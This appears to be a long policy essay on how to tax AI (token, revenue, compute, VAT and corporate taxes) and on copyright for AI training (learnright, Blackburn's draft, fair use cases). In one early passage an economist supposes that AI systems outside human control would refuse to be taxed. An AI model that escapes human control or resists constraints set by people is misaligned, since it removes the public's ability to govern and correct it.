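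In their basic model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually estimated at about 4% a year. Suppose AI capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 units from each 100 units of capital in the first year, and the capital still grows by 15.2%. A 10% tax gives them 12 units, but growth falls to 8%. People do better under the higher tax for about 15 years and worse after that. The 4% figure also depends on how willing people are to wait, and under a different but plausible assumption the best rate is about 11%.

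Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that tax policy would matter much if AI systems were outside human control, and asks why such systems would allow anyone to tax them. If people were still in charge, he would worry less about discouraging investment, because output would already be abundant.

### Why H.R. 10044 fails the final-use test

Greg Casar and his co-sponsors' bill would tax an insurer's tokens at the same rates as a household's. By Korinek and Lockwood's test, the tax is badly designed because it raises the cost of a business input. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, gave their answer when she told Leddy's publication that the bill would tax certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts". Businesses make those cuts, so a tax limited to final use by households would exempt most of the conduct that worries her.

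Economic theory partly supports this answer. The translation example assumes that the translator could find another client willing to pay $104, so hiring them for the manual costs the economy $104 of other work. If the translator would otherwise be unemployed for a year, the economy gives up far less by hiring them, and the $100 AI service may be the more expensive choice for society. How often this happens to displaced workers is therefore central to the dispute.

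Layoffs can also harm other businesses, because people who lose their wages buy less. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites an argument by the economists Falk and Tsoukalas that firms ignore this loss of demand when they automate, and that a tax on automation could make them take it into account. Such a tax, which economists call Pigouvian, is meant to change business decisions, so the usual objection that taxes distort them does not apply. The harm would still have to be large enough to justify the rate.

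Korinek and Lockwood concede that a tax on robots, computing or tokens may encourage companies to develop technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. They cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, which finds that such taxes can be worthwhile when redistributing income afterwards is costly. But making technology more favourable to workers helps only while human labour is still worth a good deal, and it achieves little once AI can do nearly everything people can do.

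H.R. 10044 is poorly suited to this goal, however. Its tax on AI sales would apply equally to a hospital that uses AI to give nurses more time with patients and to one that uses it to lay off its receptionists. Only the rule for companies that run open-weight models themselves depends on whether the model reduces workforce costs. A tax meant to discourage layoffs would need a similar test for everyone, and employers could easily dispute the result.

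#### Weinzierl's response

Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, agrees that governments will probably rely more on consumption taxes but does not think the change would be difficult. Most rich countries already have a VAT, and US income tax exempts many forms of saving, so for most households it resembles a tax on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood adopted this point in their final paper and thanked him for it.

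Weinzierl is more concerned about displaced workers. Korinek and Lockwood's model distributes tax revenue through equal payments to everyone, but he doubts that a large universal basic income would help societies adjust. He would consider subsidising work instead, including work that is now unpaid, and creating new tasks through public investment. Casar similarly prefers jobs to cash. Korinek and Lockwood maintain that payments should depend on work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to do it, such as social contact or political stability.

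Weinzierl also argues that taxes help make an economic system legitimate. Most countries tax dividends and corporate profits even though this discourages investment, perhaps because voters would not accept a system that left them untaxed. He expects pressure for such taxes to grow if a few people become extremely rich from AI. The same reasoning could support a visible tax on AI companies, even one that economists consider inefficient, although it supports taxing the owners' gains more strongly than taxing a small firm's tokens.

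### Taxes on revenue and computing

Dario Amodei has suggested a levy of about 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that the inequality AI might cause would morally justify stronger taxes. He also warned billionaires that without a good version of such a policy, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob", Roll Call reports.

A revenue tax does not have to use tokens as its unit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) favors a revenue tax over a per-token charge. It argues that the lasting profit in AI comes from owning the model and its brand, and that revenue reflects this profit better than a token count does. The simulation contains no tokens or tokenizers, so it cannot test how companies might manipulate a token count. Unless it exempts sales to businesses, a revenue tax also has the same defect as H.R. 10044, in Korinek and Lockwood's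 terms.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, was planning a variation in February 2026. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) describes it as a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI company revenues. Progressive means the rate would rise with revenue. For example, a tax of 1% on the first $1 billion and 5% on the rest would cost a company with $10 billion of revenue $460 million. Non-deductible means the company could not subtract this payment from its taxable profit, as firms usually can with excise taxes. Losing that deduction would cost a profitable company paying the 21% federal corporate tax about $97 million more.

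Schatz would spend the money on retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits, and on subsidies for state and local governments that hire displaced workers. A separate bill would require federal agencies to prioritize employment if the unemployment rate stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. Unlike H.R. 10044, this bill would respond to rising unemployment without changing the tax rate.

Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, supports taxing a different base, compute. According to the Cato Institute (2026), he called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation. A compute tax would cover some AI use that a tax on sales would miss. For example, an insurer that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would pay tax on the servers.

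Whether efficiency gains would shrink a compute tax, as Irwin and colleagues argue, depends on demand. If a company needs half the computing for each task but customers then order three times as many tasks, it uses 50% more computing in total. Irwin and colleagues discuss this effect, known as Jevons' paradox, as an objection to token taxes but do not apply it to compute taxes. They accept that computing may be easier to audit than tokens, and they are open to combining the two taxes.

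Some members of Congress would tax data centers instead. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposes taxing the centers' energy use. Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, circulated a plan in August to tax the gross receipts of US data center operators. He released further proposals in October (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). A receipts tax on operators would fall on business inputs, and it would also apply to computing unrelated to AI unless the law separated the two.

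### VAT, profits and capital gains

The table compares five taxes on a hypothetical AI company with $10 billion of sales, including $4 billion to households. The company spends $7 billion on computing and $5 billion on everything else. In the last column, better software has halved its computing costs while its prices and sales have stayed the same. Each row shows one tax on its own, leaving out losses from earlier years.

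| Tax | At first | After computing costs halve |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of revenue | $300m | $300m |
| 10% token tax on final use | $400m | $400m |
| 3% of spending on computing | $210m | $105m |
| 20% VAT | $800m | $800m |
| 21% corporate income tax | $0 | $315m |

The VAT row counts only the tax on sales to households, because business customers reclaim the VAT they pay. It includes the part that suppliers have already paid. Once the company makes a profit, the corporate tax raises more than the revenue tax, and it would keep growing if costs continued to fall.

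Economists who think existing taxes will be adequate favour a VAT. Douglas Holtz-Eakin of the American Action Forum told Bloomberg Government that he does not expect AI to displace workers too quickly for the present system to handle. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu also favours a shift towards consumption taxes, along with changes to unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of worker training. He thinks a reform should make sense whether or not AI transforms the economy. This is a good reason to prefer a broad tax, although the change would be large. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all US taxes with a single consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%.

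A corporate tax can apply to profits that a VAT taxes only when shareholders spend them. In principle, it could do this without discouraging investment. Suppose investors would finance a data center for an expected return of 8%, but earn 20% because there are few competitors. Economists call the extra 12 percentage points rent, and a tax on the rent alone would leave the project worth building. But a 20% return may instead be the reward for a risky project that could have failed, in which case taxing it heavily would discourage similar investments.

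Companies often pay much less than the official corporate tax rate. Ramzanali cites figures showing that Microsoft paid an effective federal rate of 2.4%, Amazon 1.4%, Meta 3.6% and Alphabet 7.9%, against an official rate of 21%. One reason is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it is bought. For a company with enough profit, a $1 billion purchase of servers cuts that year's tax by $210 million.

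Wyden and Senator Mark Warner would deny bonus depreciation to data centers. Analysts at the Tax Foundation object that the tax code should treat all investment alike and that data center investment might move overseas. They would tax the resulting profits instead. Companies also deduct wages immediately, so bonus depreciation alone does not favor machines over workers at the corporate level. But a company that borrows to buy servers can also deduct its interest payments, and Korinek and Lockwood note that the two deductions together can turn the tax on the investment into a subsidy. Limiting the interest deduction would address this without singling out data centers.

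The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* argues for a worldwide corporate tax with rates that rise with profit. It notes that companies pay corporate taxes only after deducting their costs, and that these taxes supply about 12% of revenue in developed countries, while income taxes and social security contributions supply more than half in most of them. ITIF responds that many groups calling for AI taxes also want to slow AI down, and notes that the trust's funder led the 2023 call for a pause in AI development. This connection may explain the trust's interest, but it does not affect how corporate taxes work.

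Capital gains taxes apply to the owners of AI companies rather than the companies themselves. Under US law, a founder whose shares rise by $1 billion owes no tax on the gain until selling them, and heirs can generally inherit the shares without anyone paying income tax on that gain. ITEP would tax such gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs. Gordon and Patel, who expect most of the gains from AI to go to capital, also recommend a broader reform of capital taxes. According to ITIF, OpenAI has also raised the possibility of higher taxes on capital gains and company profits.

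The Cato Institute rejects the premises of these reforms. It denies that labour's share of income has declined, that AI is making workers' losses worse, and that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labour. Scott Lincicome, a Cato trade analyst, would start by ending government subsidies for data centers, which he expects companies to build anyway.

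## The case for a right to license AI training

Unlike a tax, a learnright would pay copyright owners directly. Thomas Malone, a management professor at MIT, suggested the idea in 2023 and developed it with two law teachers, Frank Pasquale of Cornell and Andrew Ting of George Washington University. Other scholars either contest AI companies' fair-use defence or set it aside and propose levies. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) presents the learnright as an alternative to both approaches.

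### Why machines might need a different rule

In *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need 'Learnright,'* Malone and Pasquale (2026) describe copyright as a bargain in which nobody may copy a work without permission but anyone may learn from it. They argue that this worked because no person could absorb thousands of artists' works at once and produce variations on all of them. AI systems can, and their output competes with the originals, so customers have less reason to buy the originals and creators have less reason to make new works.

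Suppose a writer puts $40,000 worth of time into a travel guide that earns $50,000. If AI answers cut sales by 30%, the guide earns $35,000 and is no longer worth writing. A training fee of $6,000 would make it worthwhile again, but a fee of $600 would not. The incentive argument therefore depends on the size of the payments as well as the existence of the right.

Some of the predicted damage is already visible in news. Fagan (2026) describes a sharp fall in visits to publishers' websites as AI summaries replace ordinary search results, and a wave of paywalls, restrictions and lawsuits in response. Fagan warns that the supply of good material is at risk just as AI companies are depending on it more. Malone and Pasquale conclude that AI companies would gain from a learnright in the long run. But few would pay voluntarily, because a company that paid alone would bear the whole cost while its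 competitors trained for free on the new work its payments had encouraged. A law that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage within the country that passed it.

The article also makes two arguments that do not depend on incentives. Eastwood summarises both for MIT's business school in *How 'learnrights' would compensate creators for AI model training*. The first is that American AI companies use other people's work without paying, yet accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of stealing from them. This is inconsistent, but the companies could resolve the inconsistency by letting everyone learn for free. The second is that honest creative work acknowledges its influences. A learnright would pay creators without necessarily crediting them, and few policymakers have considered credit. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) finds that policy documents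 on the subject treat it almost entirely as an economic problem. The documents leave open whether removing authors' names from a dataset violates their right to attribution.

### Registration, agents and market prices

The learnright would be a seventh exclusive right, alongside the six that US copyright owners already have. According to RightsTech's *Could a 'Learnright' Be the Solution to the AI vs. Copyright Question?*, it would cover machine learning from expressive works but not human learning. Copyright is automatic, but a learnright would exist only for works that their owners had registered. The registry would list each owner and their contact details. AI companies would need permission to train on any registered work and would have to disclose what their datasets contained. Malone and Pasquale would enforce these duties with audits, rewards for whistleblowers and steep penalties.

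Pasquale and colleagues expect that most people whose work has little value as training data would not register it. The author of a hotel review would probably not bother, so an AI company could use the review without looking for its author. The company could then concentrate on licensing the works that matter most to it.

Owners would usually appoint an agent to combine many owners' works and sell a blanket licence, which covers everything the agent represents for one payment. One agent might represent the main news publishers and another a group of novelists. The model is ASCAP, a nonprofit that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers when radio stations and venues play their songs. A speaker at the Kernochan Center's *Kernochan Symposium 2024* (2024) explained that early composers could not police performances across the whole country. ASCAP sold venues a blanket licence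 to play anything in its repertory and passed the fees on to the owners.

Malone and Pasquale would leave prices to supply and demand, and expect large companies to pay more than startups. A licence based on revenue would have that effect. In 1932, ASCAP charged radio stations 5% of their advertising revenue. At 5% of revenue, an AI startup with $2 million would pay $100,000 and a company with $20 billion would pay $1 billion. The formula works badly for a developer that gives away an open-weight model and has no revenue, because the owners would receive nothing and might refuse the licence. RightsTech notes that the article does not discuss the effect on startups or open-source developers.

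### A news publisher and an illustrator

In this example, a regional news publisher registers 200,000 articles and an illustrator registers 600 drawings. Each joins an agent that keeps 10% of its licence income, the example rate in News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025), and each still owns the works. The other figures in the table are invented and assume that each agent divides its income equally among the works it represents.

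| | News publisher | Illustrator |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's annual licence income | $50m | $20m |
| Income after the agent's fee | $45m | $18m |
| Works the agent represents | 10 million articles | 30 million images |
| Works the member registered | 200,000 | 600 |
| Member's annual payment | $900,000 | $360 |

The publisher receives a useful sum, but the payment may not cover the use that keeps readers away. Pasquale and colleagues worry about readers who get a paraphrase from an AI system and never visit the publisher's website. When someone asks a chatbot about last night's council vote, it typically searches the web and summarises an article, a process called retrieval. The article need not have been in the training data. RightsTech points out that the proposal does not specify whether retrieval would require a licence. If it did not, an AI company could decline to license the publisher's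 archive and still summarise its latest stories. Blocking the company's software is not always practical, because publishers that refuse Google's crawling become harder to find in search, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market*.

The illustrator's $360 would cover only 15% of her loss if AI images replaced three of her $800 commissions. She could refuse to license, but the AI company would lose only 600 of 30 million images. Pasquale and colleagues argue that fees would stay reasonable because AI can learn from so many sources, but this also leaves a single illustrator with almost no bargaining power. An agent that could withhold all 30 million images would have much more, so her licensing income would depend heavily on the agent. If she drew the pictures as an employee, or sold the copyright to a publisher, the learnright would belong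 to the employer or the publisher.

Existing deals suggest this is a serious problem. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, analysed 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to aggregators, the companies that collect and resell other people's material. The royalties they could document for creators rounded to zero. According to the British government's impact assessment, quoted in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, most reported licences are between large rights holders and large AI developers. Owners made these deals without a learnright. A learnright would strengthen their position against AI companies, but it would not change how a publisher or an image library divides the money with the people who made the works.

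### Whether collective licensing is too cumbersome

Malone and Pasquale acknowledge that some legal scholars think collective licensing would be too cumbersome. They reply that workable payment schemes have appeared for many new technologies, and that brokers such as ProRata.AI and Tollbit already exist for AI. Their design also reduces the number of contracts by having agents represent the owners. If 10 AI companies negotiated separately with 50,000 owners, they would need 500,000 contracts. With 20 agents, they would need 200 licences, and the owners would sign 50,000 agreements with their agents. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, rejects the developers' claim that they cannot license the works they need.

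The comparison with music is weaker for dividing the money. A radio station can log the songs it plays, so ASCAP has a basis for paying each songwriter. Nobody can easily tell which drawings contributed to an AI image, and Malone and Pasquale would not try, since their audits would cover only what went into training. An agent would have to divide the fees by something measurable in the training data, such as the number of works. An equal rate per image would pay an artist with 6,000 quick sketches ten times as much as one with 600 finished drawings.

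Agents also create a competition problem. If one agent represented every major news publisher, only government intervention would limit its price. RightsTech notes that ASCAP and BMI, another music licensing organisation, operated under court supervision for decades for this reason. A federal court can set ASCAP's fee when it and a broadcaster fail to agree. The system has therefore relied on a court to set some prices, although Malone and Pasquale present it as proof that government need not set them. Having several competing agents for each kind of work would reduce the danger but require more negotiation. The opposite danger is that a few large AI companies could dictate prices to everyone else.

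### Whether scale changes what is fair

The central premise, which Malone stated in an earlier Bloomberg essay quoted by MIT News, is that "different legal protections are appropriate" when AI can process information far faster and more cheaply than people. Laws often treat the same act differently depending on its scale. For example, a trawler needs a quota where a person with a fishing rod may not, because only the trawler can empty the bay.

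The R Street Institute, a US think tank, argues that models learn patterns, relationships and styles from existing works to generate new ones, much as people do, and that copyright exists to promote this kind of progress. American judges have also disagreed about the comparison with human learning. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because one person with a model can produce countless competing works. Both decisions accepted the fair-use defence for training on lawfully acquired books, but Bruni (2026), in *Training on Trial*, finds that their analyses of market harm differed.

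Chhabria's reason concerns competition more than speed. A model that learns from a million chemistry papers to predict which compounds are toxic also works at a scale no chemist could match, but hardly anyone would use it instead of reading the journals. His reason supports a right to control training that produces substitutes for the works. Pasquale and colleagues' learnright would also apply to the toxicity model if the papers were registered. RightsTech asks how a statute could define machine learning without covering activities that are now legal, and the article offers no statutory text.

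Atkinson (2025), in *Unfair Learning*, defends creators by arguing that every argument for letting AI companies copy works without permission applies at least as well to people. If a company may download a textbook for free because its model will learn from it, a student should be allowed to do the same, and hardly anyone would have to pay for books. Atkinson concludes that AI companies should not receive an exemption that people do not have.

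His argument supports enforcing existing copyright law, but it does not justify an extra fee for learning. A company that bought one copy each of a million books at $20 apiece would spend $20 million, the same as a person who bought them all to read. Equal treatment would require no further payment for learning from them. Supporters of learnright have to show that machines should pay more than people, and the case for charging more rests on the competition machines create.

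### Unjust enrichment, style and facts

Malone and Pasquale also appeal to unjust enrichment, the doctrine that a court can order someone who gained unfairly at another's expense to pay the other back, even without a contract. AI companies clearly benefit from the works, but it is harder to show that the gain is unfair, because people also profit from books they have learned from and owe the authors nothing further. Calling the AI company's gain unjust assumes that the company should have paid, so the doctrine adds little to the argument about scale. It would also be difficult to use in court, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. US courts have often dismissed unjust-enrichment claims for this reason. This obstacle matters less for Malone and Pasquale's purposes, because they use the doctrine mainly as a moral reason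 for Congress to act.

A learnright would protect style and facts only indirectly, by controlling the use of registered works in training. Pasquale and colleagues begin with an artist whose distinctive style AI can imitate cheaply, and with news that AI can paraphrase without infringing copyright. But if the artist refused a licence, a company could still train on the work of her imitators, or a customer could describe her style to a model that had not been trained on her drawings. Similarly, a publisher that broke a story would have no claim if a company trained on another newspaper's account of it.

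In another respect, the right would go further than copyright. An economist who trained a small model on registered news articles to measure business confidence would need a licence, even if the model only produced numbers. Copyright leaves facts and ideas free partly so that others can build on them. Under a learnright, people could still build on them for free, but they would have to pay to do so with a machine.

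### Consent before use

Campaigners who call for an "opt-in" rule usually mean that a company must get permission before it trains on a work. *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025) compares opt-in to Spotify, which needs permission before it can offer a song, and opt-out to YouTube, which may carry a video until the owner objects. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* argues that requiring opt-in consent would confirm that creators have the final say over their work and force technology companies to build systems that respect their decisions.

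Another practical argument for consent is that owners cannot opt out copies of their work that other people have posted (Newton-Rex, 2024, *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*). An illustrator can block AI crawlers on her own website, but not on a bookshop's page that displays her cover. *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, the politician Jensen's 2026 report to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, criticizes the EU's text-and-data-mining exception for putting the burden on owners and paying them nothing. Its draft resolution asks member states to make clear that such exceptions do not cover AI training.

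Malone and Pasquale also call their system opt-in, but they mean that creators would opt in to protection. An illustrator who had never heard of the registry would have no learnright to stop companies from training on her drawings. For her, this resembles an opt-out rule, since doing nothing leaves her unprotected. Pasquale and Sun (2024) had earlier proposed a streamlined opt-out.

Registration would still be an improvement on blocking crawlers. It would cover the work wherever it appears, so a company would also need permission to use the copy on the bookshop's page, if it could recognise the drawing. A true consent rule would protect the illustrator even if she did nothing, but companies would also have to find the author of every hotel review. Pasquale and colleagues accept weaker protection for people who do not register in order to make licensing practical.

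### The 2026 campaigns and Marsha Blackburn's draft

Several groups campaigned against unlicensed training in 2026. The Human Artistry Campaign launched the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" initiative, and the Creators Coalition on AI organised people from the creative industries. Nearly 10,000 writers contributed to *Don't Steal This Book*, which contains only their names. Malone and Pasquale see these campaigners as natural allies.

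The slogans, however, imply that unlicensed training is already illegal, whereas Malone and Pasquale want to create a right because current law may not provide one. The blogger giovanh (2025) draws this distinction in *Why training AI can't be IP theft* and finds Malone and Pasquale's position more honest. Authors suing AI companies have a reason not to ask Congress for a new right, since doing so could suggest that they lack one now. The Authors Guild, which represents US writers, has instead sought a law that would "clarify" that AI companies need permission.

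Blackburn (2026), *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a section headed as a clarification of fair use. It provides that unauthorized copying or "computational processing" of copyrighted works to train or develop AI "shall not constitute fair use". A company that copied a novel for training without permission would lose its main defence against an infringement suit. The draft would not establish a registry, agents or fees. Owners could refuse permission or negotiate a licence, and their bargaining position would be strong because US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

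The section has no exception for research, nonprofit developers or small companies. It would apply equally to the toxicity model and to a chatbot that writes novels. It would also cover distillation, the training of one model on another's output. The draft would presume that the new model incorporates the copyrighted material used to train the first, unless the developer proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence. That would be difficult for a startup, which would seldom know what the larger company had trained on.

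Another clause would make it infringement for AI to generate content that "reproduces or derives from" copyrighted works. This could help the news publisher more than a learnright would, because an AI summary arguably derives from the article whether the system got the article through training or retrieval. But courts might read the clause as covering only output that uses the author's protected expression.

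A separate part of the draft comes closest to the consent principle. It covers works that carry provenance information (machine-readable data about where a work came from). Anyone who knowingly used such a work to train AI for a commercial purpose would need the owner's express, informed consent and would have to follow the owner's terms, including any on payment. An owner could sue for compensation within four years of discovering a violation. The table compares the three approaches.

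| | Learnright | Blackburn: fair use | Blackburn: provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner must do | Register the work for AI training | Nothing, although US owners must generally register the copyright before suing | Keep provenance information with the work |
| What the AI company needs | A licence for each registered work, often through an agent | Permission for every copyrighted work it copies | Express consent for each such work it uses commercially |
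| If the owner does nothing | No learnright | The owner is still protected | No protection under this part |

Creators' groups and media companies support the draft. *What They Are Saying* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, lists the Authors Guild, BMI, the Recording Industry Association of America and the Motion Picture Association among the bill's backers. David Israelite, who heads the National Music Publishers' Association, said the bill would protect creators from "fake fair use arguments" and leave room for market solutions. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation opposes the bill and argues that provisions including the fair-use section would irreparably damage American leadership in technology.

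Blackburn's office presents the bill as a way to put President Trump's AI framework into law, but on training the bill would contradict the framework. The White House wants to leave fair use to the courts, and it states in the framework that it believes training on copyrighted material is lawful. In September 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence in a copyright case, Giella reports. Blackburn's proposal was still a discussion draft in late November. Giella lists two other Senate bills that would impose civil liability for training on some or all copyrighted material, the COPIED Act and the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which also covers personal data.

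Performers have made more progress on a narrower demand. On June 18, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorised AI imitations (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026). A singer could use it against a cloned voice, but it would not give the illustrator a claim over an imitation of her style.

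## The case for leaving training free

Opponents of a new training right argue that copyright has always let people learn from any work they may lawfully read, and that the law should treat machine learning the same way. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, McSherry and Noble (2026) warn that the dispute affects billions of people who have no part in the lawsuits, including researchers, journalists and people with disabilities. AI companies make many of the same arguments when they claim fair use, so judges have already tested some of them.

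### Learning, copying and analysis

The blogger giovanh points out that the rights the statute reserves to owners do not include learning. A painter can decide whether to show a picture, but cannot show it and forbid visitors to learn from it. giovanh accepts that companies are using artists' published work to compete with them and calls this "bad", but expects a new right to do artists more harm than good.

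One danger is that the learnright would spread to people. giovanh argues that if painters needed a licence for every influence, only large corporations could manage the paperwork. The learnright would apply only to machines, which answers most of this objection. But human and machine learning are harder to separate when a person learns with a machine, like the economist who would need a licence to train a small model on news articles.

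The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research centre, argued in comments on a British government consultation that a finished model retains only statistical information about language. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, for example, has one parameter for every 100 tokens, so it could store at most a small part of what it processed. Most of what it retains is general information that nobody owns, such as which words tend to follow others.

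The New York Times alleges that ChatGPT has reproduced its articles word for word (Associated Press, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). ICLE replies that developers can greatly reduce how much text a model memorises by preparing training data carefully.

US courts have also long allowed people to copy whole works to analyse them. In 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, approved Google's scanning of books for a search tool that showed users short snippets. It had earlier allowed a group of university libraries to scan books for searching and for readers who cannot use print. Another appeals court approved a plagiarism checker that stored students' essays. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, has defended this kind of copying since 2009. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, he argues that training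 follows the same pattern, because the copying is an intermediate step that doesn't ordinarily pass the author's expression on to the public.

The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told a New York court that the older cases are different. Most obviously, a chatbot can produce the kind of text its developer copied, whereas Google's tool helped readers find books and the plagiarism checker did not write essays. The US Copyright Office answered in 2025 that a student may learn from every book in a library, but that this does not entitle the student to copy them all. The companies therefore still need the fair-use defence.

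### The four factors applied to training

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning it adds something with a new purpose or character instead of replacing the original. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that a newspaper publishes an article to inform readers, while an AI company copies it to find statistical patterns for a system that can edit emails or translate.

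The Copyright Alliance denies that training is transformative and relies on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol. Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court decided that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith because both pictures were used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. For AI, it is hard to decide which purposes to compare. Extracting patterns from news articles has a different purpose from reporting the news, but a chatbot that answers questions about the news has a similar purpose to a newspaper.

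Under the second factor, the nature of the work, a novel gets stronger protection than a factual report. The factor therefore helps a company that trains on news more than one that trains on fiction, but it rarely decides a case.

The third factor is the amount copied. AI companies copy entire works, which would usually count against them, but judges also consider whether the purpose required it and how much reached the public. Google, for example, copied whole books but showed the public only snippets. According to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*, the Justice Department argues that the second and third factors both favour training, because training does not give the public a competing copy.

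The fourth fair use factor is the effect on the market for the work. A model that printed a novel on request would replace sales of it, and courts readily count that as harm. Copyright owners also want to count the licence fees that AI companies did not pay. The companies call this circular, because they owe a fee only if they need permission, which is what the court has to decide.

The Second Circuit avoided the circularity in a 1994 case that the Copyright Alliance cites. Scientists at Texaco had photocopied journal articles, and the court counted the publishers' lost licence fees because a workable system for buying such licences already existed. The Copyright Alliance argues that there is now a robust market for AI licences too. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, and that deals which buy access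 or avoid a lawsuit do not prove that a broader market exists. Because of the Texaco precedent, this point matters more in New York than in California, where the two decisions on generative AI were made.

### Bartz, Kadrey and Ross

The table shows which side each factor favoured in the first three US rulings on AI training.

| Factor | Bartz v. Anthropic (2025) | Kadrey v. Meta (2025) | Thomson Reuters v. Ross, trial court (2025) |
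|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Ross |
| Amount copied | Anthropic | Meta | Ross |
| Effect on the market | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes | No |

In Bartz, three authors sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books, but did not allege that Claude had reproduced their work for users. Judge William Alsup called the training "transformative—spectacularly so" and refused to count lost licence fees or competition from new AI writing as harm. He thought it would be "unthinkable" to charge people each time they drew on a book to write something new.

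Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic acquired the books. He found that fair use covered scanning printed books the company had bought, but not building a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claim, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided Kadrey. Thirteen authors had sued Meta, which had taken their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative. Unlike Alsup, he treated the downloading as part of the training and did not rule it unlawful by itself. Meta's expert could not make Llama produce more than 50 words of any of the authors' books. Like Alsup, Chhabria rejected the claim for lost licence fees as circular.

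He then proposed a theory of harm, market dilution, that might have won the authors the case. Suppose readers buy a million romance novels a year, spread evenly over 5,000 titles, so that each sells 200 copies. If people use AI to write another 5,000 and readers buy no more books, average sales fall to 100, even if none of the new novels copies an old one. Chhabria thought this could badly hurt writers of typical romances and spy novels, and that AI companies would often lose when authors proved it. The thirteen authors had offered almost no evidence of it, so he ruled for Meta.

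Critics respond that the same thing would happen if 5,000 new human novelists entered the market after reading the old books, and the law would not treat their competition as infringement. Sag also considers an individual right a poor fit for a collective harm. If Meta had left one author's novels out of the training data, Llama would have written romances just as well and that author's sales would have fallen just as far. Supporters of the theory can reply that the court should imagine removing all the copyrighted novels, because the company copied them all and every author faces the same problem. The size of the harm would then depend on how well a model trained only on novels whose copyright had expired could write romances.

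Sag accepts that indirect substitution may count as harm "in appropriate circumstances". Lawyers dispute how much weight the theory deserves, because Chhabria did not need it to decide the case. Lee (2025), a law professor at Santa Clara University, told a Senate subcommittee that both this part of Kadrey and Alsup's comments on piracy were dicta, which do not bind other courts.

#### The Third Circuit's ruling in Ross

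The only appeals ruling on AI training concerns a legal search engine. Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, publishes headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a competitor that would answer plain-language questions with passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each pairing a legal question with passages that the contractor's staff had rated from "great" to "irrelevant". The staff based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the trial judge found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes.

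On September 29, 2026, a unanimous Third Circuit panel affirmed the judgment for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the panel that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes for a purpose much like Westlaw's, hoped to replace Westlaw, and advertised its service against Westlaw's.

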